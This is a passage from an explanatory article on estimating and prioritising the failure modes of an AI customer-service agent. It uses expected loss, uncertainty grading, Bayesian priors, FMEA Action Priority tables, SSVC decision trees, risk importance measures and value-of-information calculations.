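The analyst can also turn the triplets into a curve by sorting the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adding up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad. For failure B, a session has a 0.04% chance of a deletion that costs $2,500 to repair and a 0.01% chance of one that causes $90,000 of permanent harm. The curve therefore shows a 0.05% chance of at least $2,500 of harm and a 0.01% chance of at least $90,000. The mean harm is $10 a session, but that figure doesn't show that $9 of it comes from the $90,000 cases.

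Critics of a large study of nuclear reactor safety said that no list of accident scenarios could be complete. Kaplan and Garrick, writing partly in response, said that the same was true of any alternative to building reactors. They also proposed adding a scenario called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an online textbook, describes this scenario as a common device.

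The company can estimate the frequency of "other" better by counting the new rows it added during the year than by counting the failures recorded under "other". The second count is always zero, because a new failure gets its own row as soon as somebody notices it. If the company's agent handled 240,000 sessions in a year, applying the rule of three to that zero would give an upper limit of 1 in 80,000 sessions. But if the company added four rows that year, unlisted failures turned up about once in 60,000 sessions, which is above that limit. Counting new rows still leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and it doesn't show how severe the next one will be.

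Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability. Frequency is how often something would happen over many trials, and probability is a degree of belief, which they calibrate against a lottery. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a basket containing the numbers 1 to 1,000. An analyst can therefore have a distribution of beliefs about a single frequency and be, say, 90% confident that it is below some value.

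### Strength of knowledge

Two probabilities can be equal even if one has far better evidence behind it. In *Risk assessment and risk management*, Aven (2016) therefore proposes reporting each probability with a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is. He especially criticises the use of expected loss as a general definition of risk, though he accepts that expected values can be informative for large populations.

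Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, give criteria for grading that knowledge. Uncertainty is significant if even one of these is true: experts don't understand the process well, the analysis makes strong simplifications, data are missing or unreliable, or experts disagree. It is minor only if the process is well understood, the assumptions are very reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data and experts broadly agree. Anything in between is moderate. The company might grade its register like this:

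| Failure mode | Uncertainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | Moderate | The test questions may not match what customers ask |
| B. Records deleted by mistake | Significant | Every observed deletion happened in simulation |
| C. Another customer's data shown | Significant | No leaks in testing, and assessors disagree about the harm |
| D. Refund wrongly granted | Moderate | Customers may change their requests once they learn what works |

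Flage and Aven combine this grade with sensitivity, meaning how small a change in an estimate would alter the conclusion. Suppose the company sets up a dedicated team for any failure that costs more than $300,000 a month. Each of the four failures would have to cost 1.5 times its estimate to reach that threshold. A would need an error rate of 3%, which is well above its interval. B would need 15 deletions a month instead of 10, and a simulation could easily be wrong by that much. C would need a leak rate of 1 in 2,000, which 3,000 clean tests don't rule out.

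The grades are ordinal, and Flage and Aven leave the boundaries between them to the analyst's judgement, so two teams could grade the same evidence differently. A team that numbered the grades from 1 to 3 and multiplied them into the loss would reintroduce the discounts and penalties described above. The grades are useful mainly for the reasons recorded with them, which someone else can check. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise want assessors to document their assumptions, because an assessment may become invalid when an assumption fails.

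Where data are scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, rather than precisely. A band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be reasonable for C's leak rate, but a band from 1% to 10% for A would discard most of what the company learned from 10,000 tests.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, does something similar. It uses fixed terms for likelihood, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%. It separately rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The company could write that C is very unlikely to cost more than $600,000 a month, but that it has low confidence in this because nobody has compared the test retrievals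 with real ones. This confidence is different from the 95% attached to an interval, which describes how the calculation performs and not how well the tests match real use.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians would object to the separate confidence rating because a full probability distribution over the frequency and the harm already contains the uncertainty. If the company has little confidence that C's cost will stay below $600,000, they would say, it should give a higher probability to a cost above that. Kaplan and Garrick reject the complaint that analysts sometimes have too few data to use probability, writing that in such cases there is "nothing else one can do but use probability".

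The reply is strongest when the distribution reflects more than sampling error. For B, the company might judge with 95% probability that real sessions produce between a third and three times as many deletions as simulated ones, with a median ratio of one. If the ratio is assumed to be lognormal, combining it with the sampling error widens B's interval from $148,000–$264,000 to about $64,000–$621,000. The expected loss also rises, from $200,000 to about $236,000, because tripling the loss adds more dollars than cutting it to a third would remove. Uncertainty can therefore justify a higher expected loss, by a calculated amount, without an added penalty.

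But the factor of three is a judgement, and so is the prior for C. Choosing the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform one halves C's expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick, who hold that two rational people with identical information must assign the same probabilities, would have the company base its prior on experience with similar systems. If comparable agents had averaged one leak in 20,000 retrievals, a simple prior with that mean would cut C's expected loss to about $26,000. This estimate is better only if those agents really are comparable.

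In a simpler example from Aven, an analyst knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and is most likely to be ½. Many different distributions fit, and choosing one adds information the analyst doesn't have. A Bayesian could average over the candidates, but would then have to choose the weights. Even a team that uses full distributions should therefore write down where those distributions came from. Flage and Aven would agree with the Bayesians that a probability is not itself uncertain, since it expresses the assessor's uncertainty. But they worry that the assumptions behind it may be wrong, and that a reader can't see them in the number.

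The Bayesian reply doesn't defend reporting only the mean of the distribution. A and C both have an expected loss of about $200,000, but starting from a uniform prior for each frequency, and taking exposure and severity as known, they have very different chances of exceeding a given loss:

| Expected failures cost more than | Chance for A | Chance for C |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 a month | over 99.9% | 61% |
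| $200,000 a month | 52% | 37% |
| $400,000 a month | under 0.1% | 14% |
| $600,000 a month | under 0.1% | 5% |

C is less likely than A to cost more than $200,000, but far more likely to cost more than $400,000. This difference matters to a company that couldn't afford to lose $600,000 a month. A company could ignore it if it had to make one decision now and cared only about its average loss.

The mean also doesn't show how much new evidence should change the estimate, which affects whether further testing is worthwhile. If another 3,000 tests found no leaks, C's expected loss would fall by half, to about $100,000. If the company had instead estimated the same leak rate from 1,000 leaks in about 3 million tests, another 3,000 tests without a leak would lower the expected loss by only about $200.

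## Ranking failures and choosing a response

The company now has an expected loss and an interval for each failure in its register, and has to decide what to do first. The size of a failure doesn't settle this alone. An expensive failure may be even more expensive to fix, and one that may never have happened may need a test before it needs a fix. This procedure covers both the ranking and the response:

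1. Write down the exposure, frequency, severity and uncertainty of each failure, in real units where possible.
2. Set aside any failure that is smaller than another on every input. It can usually wait until the team has dealt with the larger one.
3. Check each failure against a severity limit, which is an amount of harm that the company won't risk above a stated probability. Anything over the limit gets a safeguard, whatever its expected loss.
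4. Compare the expected losses of the remaining failures, along with their intervals. Treat failures as tied if their intervals overlap heavily.
5. Name the main driver. To choose a response, this usually means the input that the team can change most. If the interval is very wide, it means the input that contributes most of the uncertainty.
6. Choose a response that acts on the driver, and start with the responses that save most for their cost.

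### Failures that are larger on every input

One failure dominates another if its exposure, frequency and severity are all at least as high and at least one is higher. Suppose the agent also misstates a shop's opening hours in 1% of 200,000 answers a month, and each error costs $1. Failure A dominates this error because it happens in 2% of 5 million answers and costs $2 each time. The comparison requires no weights or multiplication, so it works even with ordinal ratings, as long as the two failures don't share a rating that hides a difference between them.

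Dominance leaves many pairs of failures unranked. If the three inputs vary independently, one failure dominates the other in only a quarter of pairs (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). Dominance is rarer still when the more common failures are milder. It cannot rank any of the six pairs in the example register, because those failures have equal expected losses and a failure that dominated another would have a higher expected loss.

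The result can also depend on the unit of opportunity. D's frequency is 20%, or 5% if the company also counts valid refund requests. Another failure with 4,000 opportunities, a frequency of 10% and a severity of $100 is lower than D on every input if D's frequency is 20%, but has a higher frequency than D if D's is 5%. Comparing the number of failures avoids this problem, because D happens 1,000 times a month whichever unit is used and the other failure happens 400 times.

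A dominated failure may still be worth fixing at once. The error about opening hours costs $2,000 a month, and if somebody can correct it in an hour, there is no reason to wait until A is fixed.

### Severity-first rules and severity limits

A severity-first rule ranks the more severe failure higher, however rare it is. Wheeler's SOD code works this way. The rule suits people who believe that no number of small harms is as bad as a disaster, but it can use up the whole budget on events that almost never happen.

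Suppose the agent would delete a large business customer's whole account once a century, at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss is about $1,667 a month. If a manual review of every deletion would prevent this for $100,000 a month, a severity-first rule would require the company to pay for the review before doing anything about A. Somebody could probably then think of a rarer and more severe failure, and the rule would require the company to spend money on that next.

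In an expected loss, a 1% chance of losing $2 million counts the same as a certain loss of $20,000, which is misleading for a company that couldn't survive losing $2 million. Such a company could set a severity limit, requiring a safeguard for any failure with more than a 1 in 500 chance a year of costing $1 million or more. Deleting a whole account once a century is over that limit. The team can stop adding safeguards once the chance is below 1 in 500, and it can choose the cheapest way to get there. For example, limiting the agent to one record per session might take an engineer a day.

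Limits also have faults. A $1 million limit doesn't cover a failure that costs $990,000. A team could split one failure mode into ten narrower ones, each with a tenth of the probability, and bring them all under the limit without making anything safer. The limit should therefore apply to related failures together. No realistic test can confirm a 1 in 500 chance of failure a year, so the company has to rely mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

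### Action Priority tables

The car industry has tried to give severity more weight without ranking by severity alone. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the ratings, they look up the combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. According to Durivage's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, the team must find a suitable action or improve its controls if the priority is High, should do so if it is Medium, and could do so if it is Low.

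Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condenses the tables into one grid. These are some of the grades it gives:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |
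| 10 | 4 | 4 | 160 | High |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 | High |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 210 | Low |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 54 | High |

The table improves on the RPN in some cases. For example, it ranks a dangerous defect that happens fairly often above a trivial one with the same RPN. But it still relies on weights, because the committee that filled in the cells decided how much occurrence or detection makes up for severity, and these weights vary across the table. At a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 4, raising occurrence from 3 to 4 moves a failure from Low to High, skipping Medium. At a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3, a detection rating of 4 gives Low, 5 or 6 gives Medium, and 7 gives High. At a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 8 or more, detection makes no difference to the priority.

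Any failure with an occurrence rating of 1 ranks as Low in the table, even if it could kill someone and nobody could detect it. That is reasonable when the rating is based on good evidence, but dangerous when it is a guess. The table has no column for the quality of the evidence or for exposure.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings to see how much work each method would create. About 5,140 had an RPN of at least 100, a threshold that one FMEA textbook recommends. Action Priority rated about 3,200 High and about 5,250 High or Medium, so it reduces the number of required actions only if the team ignores those rated Medium. A real list of failures would have a different mix of ratings, and the simulation can't show whether the High failures are the ones most worth fixing.

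### Decision trees and who sets the branches

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to CVSS that ranks software vulnerabilities without scores. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* gives one reason for avoiding numbers. CVSS allows an error of half a point, so a score of 8.9, just below the line for "critical", has about a 40% chance of belonging above it.

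An analyst who uses SSVC answers a few questions with fixed options and follows the branches of a tree to an action. Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, give a tree for organisations that install patches. It has four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw? (none, public proof of concept, active)
- How easily can attackers reach the system? (small, controlled, open)
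- How useful is the flaw to an attacker? (laborious, efficient, super effective)
- How much would an attack affect people's well-being and the organisation's mission? (low, medium, high, very high)

The actions are to defer the patch, install it on the normal schedule, install it out of cycle, or install it immediately.

A decision tree's ranking depends on the action assigned to each branch. Suppose the customer-service company builds a small tree that asks whether staff can reverse the harm and whether the failure happens more than 100 times a month. Failures that are both irreversible and common get "immediate", and those that are both reversible and rare get "defer". The actions for the other two branches are a matter of opinion. If irreversible but rare failures get "immediate" and reversible but common ones get "scheduled", B ranks above A and D. If the company swaps those two labels,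 A and D rank above B. The company can't place failure C on a branch until it decides what to assume about a leak that nobody has seen.

Spring and colleagues acknowledge this. They leave each team to choose labels that reflect how much risk it accepts, and want the team to document them. Every combination of answers has its own row in a text file, so someone who disagrees can point to the exact row. They also suggest using permutation importance to check for hidden weights. An analyst shuffles the answers to one question at random and measures how much the outcomes change. If they don't change, the question has no influence and the team can drop it.

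They also warn that a tree with four outcomes may be too big if it has more than 60 combinations of answers, because analysts then spend time on distinctions that don't affect the action. Their own tree for installing patches has 108 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 4).

The method uses cautious defaults when information is missing. An organisation that doesn't know how reachable its system is should assume the system is open, and one that doesn't know the effect on safety should assume the effect is major. If searches find no exploit and everything else is at its default, the tree gives "scheduled". This is better than treating unknowns as zero, but an analyst who sees only the action can't tell whether anyone has studied the flaw.

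Agreement between raters is limited. In a pilot of the first version, six analysts each assessed nine vulnerabilities, once as a software supplier and once as an organisation installing the patch. They worked separately, then met to discuss their differences and could change their answers. Spring and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters:

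| Judgement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| System exposure | 0.48 |
| Mission impact | 0.15 |
| Safety impact | 0.12 |
| Final action, as installer | 0.30 |
| Final action, as supplier | 0.23 |

The analysts mostly agreed about exploitation, which they could judge from the facts they were given, but agreed much less about how bad the consequences would be. Some of the gap arose because mission and safety impact had five options each, which left more room to disagree. Five of the six analysts had written the method, and all six had the same information sheets, so outsiders might well have agreed less. Spring and colleagues later rewrote several definitions but did not repeat the test.

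Language models may not solve this problem. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compared the actions that resulted from models' SSVC answers with those that resulted from official answers. It found that the models tended to give vulnerabilities too high a priority, which it likens to a common fault of CVSS.

A single answer can also change the priority of many items in the queue. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied a US government version of SSVC to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. When the effect on mission and well-being was set to medium, the top three priority groups contained 8, 13 and 37 vulnerabilities. When it was set to high, they together contained more than half of the 600. An organisation that overstates its own importance could easily end up with too many high-priority vulnerabilities for the ranking to be useful.

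### Risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth

The rules above rank failures. A team also has to decide which safeguards to improve and which ones it must not let break. Nuclear engineers have measures for both. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

risk reduction worth = present risk ÷ risk if the safeguard never failed

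risk achievement worth = risk if the safeguard always failed ÷ present risk

Risk reduction worth helps to find the improvements that could lower risk most, and risk achievement worth helps to find the parts that most need testing and maintenance.

Suppose the agent already has two safeguards. One blocks 99% of mistaken deletions, so the ten that happen each month come from 1,000 attempts. The other catches half of all wrong policy answers, so the 100,000 that reach customers come from a total of 200,000. The four failures in the register together cost $800,000 a month.

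| | Check on deletions | Check on policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors it misses | 1% | 50% |
| Total loss now | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Total loss if it never failed | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Total loss if it always failed | $20,600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Risk achievement worth | 25.75 | 1.25 |

Perfecting either check would save the same amount. But if a software update disabled the check on deletions, the monthly loss would rise almost 26-fold, while losing the check on answers would raise it by only a quarter. The company should therefore test the check on deletions after every update, a need that nobody could identify from B's expected loss.

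*Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that a safeguard's risk achievement worth can't exceed one divided by its probability of failure. The check on answers fails half the time, so its maximum is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. An unreliable safeguard can't have a high value because the present risk already includes its frequent failures.

They also compare two ways to reduce risk. In their simplest example, a system relies on one part that fails 10% of the time, so the part's risk achievement worth is 10. Adding a backup that fails half the time halves the risk and leaves the part's risk achievement worth at 10. Halving the part's failure rate reduces the risk by the same amount but raises its risk achievement worth to 20, because the system now depends on the part staying reliable.

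For B, the company could likewise either make deletions reversible, which would cut the severity to $500, or improve the check until it misses only 0.025% of mistaken deletions. Either would reduce B's loss to $5,000 a month. If the check then failed completely, the company's total loss would rise from $605,000 to $1.1 million with reversible deletions, but to $20.6 million with the improved check alone. Making deletions reversible is therefore safer, although both options have the same expected loss.

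Importance measures also have limits. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the US nuclear regulator that analysts usually calculate them for one part at a time, so they can miss a group of parts that matters only collectively. If both of the agent's checks use the same language model, one bad update could disable them together. The committee also objected that the thresholds for "high" importance vary between applications, and that their relation to actual risk is unknown. Omissions from the model distort the results as well. If the company left A out of its register, the risk reduction worth of the check on deletions would rise from 1.33 to 1.5, even though the check had not changed.

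*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio for AI agents. It divides the probability of a catastrophe under baseline controls by its probability under the controls being studied. For a simulated warehouse robot, the ratio was 1.527, as the controls lowered the probability from about 77% to 51%. This ratio is easy to understand, but Karim and colleagues then combine it with several other factors to get a risk score of 2,563,283. They say that such scores are only for comparison and aren't calibrated to monetary or physical losses, so most of the seven digits probably mean very little.

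### Responses for the example register

The register's four expected losses are equal and three of the four intervals are similar, so the ranking in step 4 is a tie. The responses are easier to separate:

| Failure mode | Response | Input it changes | Expected loss afterwards | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Wrong policy answer | Send common questions to a fixed page | Exposure, from 5,000,000 to 1,000,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
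| B. Records deleted by mistake | Make deletion reversible | Severity, from $20,000 to $500 | $5,000 | $195,000 |
| C. Another customer's data shown | Run 30,000 tests first | Uncertainty about frequency | Upper limit of about $60,000 if no test fails | Unknown |
| D. Refund wrongly granted | Fix the refund rule | Frequency, from 20% to 2% | $20,000 | $180,000 |

The $160,000 saving for A assumes that the agent would still get 2% of the remaining questions wrong. That could easily be false, because common questions are often the easy ones. Suppose the agent gets 1% of routine questions and 11% of difficult ones wrong, as in the earlier example, and the page takes over 4 million routine questions. The agent is left with 500,000 of each type and gets 60,000 wrong, which costs $120,000. The saving is then $80,000, less than the $150,000 the company might save by rewriting the confusing help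 page. The company should check which questions produce the errors before it decides. It should also have someone check the fixed page carefully, since one mistake there could mislead millions of readers.

Fixing the refund rule could also have side effects. If the new rule wrongly refused 1% of the 15,000 valid requests, 150 customers a month would lose money they were owed. The company needs to add these refusals to the register as a new failure and subtract their cost from the saving.

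The order of work depends on how long each fix takes. Suppose one team makes all three fixes, and the refund rule (D) needs one week, the fixed page (A) two and reversible deletion (B) six. The monthly saving per week of work is $180,000 for D, $80,000 for A and $32,500 for B. If the team works in that order, the company loses about $604,000 while it waits for the fixes, counting four weeks to a month. It loses about $968,000 if the team starts with the largest monthly saving and works in the order B, D, A. Starting with D and A delays B by three weeks but brings the other two savings sooner. The order stays the same even if A saves only $80,000 a month.

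B may still need an interim safeguard because of the severity limit. Until deletion is reversible, the company could restrict the agent to one record per session or have a person approve each deletion.

### Whether to test or fix first

For C, the company has to decide whether more testing is worth the money. The value of information is how much a test improves the expected result of a decision. If the company would do the same thing whatever the test showed, the test has no value for that decision.

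Suppose that stopping leaks would require rebuilding the way the agent looks up customers, at a cost of $1.5 million. The 30,000 tests would cost $60,000 and take a month. To keep the calculation short, suppose there are only two possibilities. There is a one in three chance that the agent leaks data once in 1,000 retrievals, which costs $600,000 a month, and a two in three chance that it never does. The expected loss is then $200,000 a month, as in the register. Over one year, the choices compare like this:

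| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 × $200,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Rebuild now | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Test, then rebuild only if the agent leaks | $60,000 + ⅓ × ($600,000 + $1,500,000) | $760,000 |

The $600,000 in the last row is the cost of a month's leaks during testing. Testing first still saves $740,000 compared with the next best choice, because there is a good chance the company doesn't need the rebuild. If the rebuild cost less than $390,000, the company should do it without waiting for the tests. The company can therefore also take a cheap precaution, such as asking customers for their account number, without waiting.

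The saving from testing first depends on the starting assumptions. If the company uses the full range of leak rates implied by a uniform prior and the 3,000 clean tests, testing first saves only about $118,000, and there is roughly an even chance that the new tests will find enough leaks to justify the rebuild anyway. Testing first is the best choice under both assumptions, but the larger figure would be a poor guide to how much the company should pay for the tests.

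The decision also determines how many tests to run. The rebuild pays for itself within a year if the agent leaks more than about once in 4,800 retrievals. An agent that leaks at that rate could easily have passed the first 3,000 tests, but it would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing 30,000. Rarer leaks could still go undetected, but at $600 each they wouldn't justify the rebuild.

More tests won't resolve the disagreement about severity. After 30,000 clean tests, the upper limit is 100 leaks a month. That many leaks would cost $60,000 a month at $600 each, but $510,000 at $5,100 each, the figure that applies if one leak in 1,000 leads to a death. If the assessors can't rule out the higher figure, the company may have good reason to rebuild even after a clean result.

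### When one number is enough

There is still a good case for a single number. A company has one budget, and whoever divides it between the agent, the warehouse and the delivery vans needs a common unit to compare wrong answers, leaked data and back injuries.

A stated price also makes decisions more consistent. Suppose one team spends $500,000 to prevent ten leaks, while ten other teams each turn down a project that would prevent ten leaks for $50,000. The company could have prevented 100 leaks for the same money. People who judge each project separately can easily miss this, but it is obvious once every team has to write down the cost per leak prevented.

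Expected loss is also sound arithmetic, unlike the RPN, because its inputs are on ratio scales.

Some evidence supports even scores built from ratings. NIST compared the CVSS equation with the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS and found a close but imperfect match, which partly answers the complaint that nobody had justified the formula. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people completed the same AIVSS questionnaire that one rater had already used to score the threats. Their answers produced the same severity band as the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Broad bands probably helped, since raters can disagree on several of the 21 questions and still reach the same band.

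In a follow-up survey reported in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 68% of 59 CVSS users gave different severity ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Even if users rated vulnerabilities consistently, their scores might still measure the wrong thing.

Scores in real units, such as probabilities, can also be inaccurate. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. Of the exploited vulnerabilities that Koscinski and colleagues studied, fewer than 20% had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before the US government added them to its list of exploited flaws. Low probabilities can be correct for rare events, but a team that waited for a probability above 50% would not have acted on most of these vulnerabilities before they were listed.

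CERT/CC, despite its objections to scores, accepts that numbers are more useful when data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure. It argues that vulnerability management doesn't yet meet either condition. For an AI system's failures, an expected loss is enough to set priorities when:

- the inputs are in real units and come from evidence that resembles real use
- the people involved agree on a price for the harm
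- no failure exceeds a severity limit or violates anyone's rights
- each loss is small enough for the company to care only about the average
- the order would stay the same anywhere within the intervals

Failure D comes close to meeting the first four conditions, because the company knows what a refund costs and bears the loss itself. Failure A does too, if the test questions match what customers ask. Failure C fails the first two conditions, and Failure B may exceed the severity limit. None of the four meets the last condition, because their intervals overlap.

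The company can still put one number at the top of each entry if it keeps the parts underneath:

| | A. Wrong policy answer | C. Another customer's data shown |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per month | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% interval from testing | $174,000 to $229,000 | $0 to $600,000 |
| Calculation | 5,000,000 × 2% × $2 | 1,000,000 × 1 in 3,002 × $600 |
| Main doubt | Whether test questions match real ones | Whether leaks happen, and how much harm they do |
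| Who bears the harm | Customers who asked | Customers whose data the agent reveals |
| Main driver | Exposure, if a fixed page can take most questions | Frequency, which is largely unknown |
| Response | Check which questions cause errors, then build the page | Run 30,000 tests |

A manager who disagrees with the $600 can then change it and recalculate the loss.
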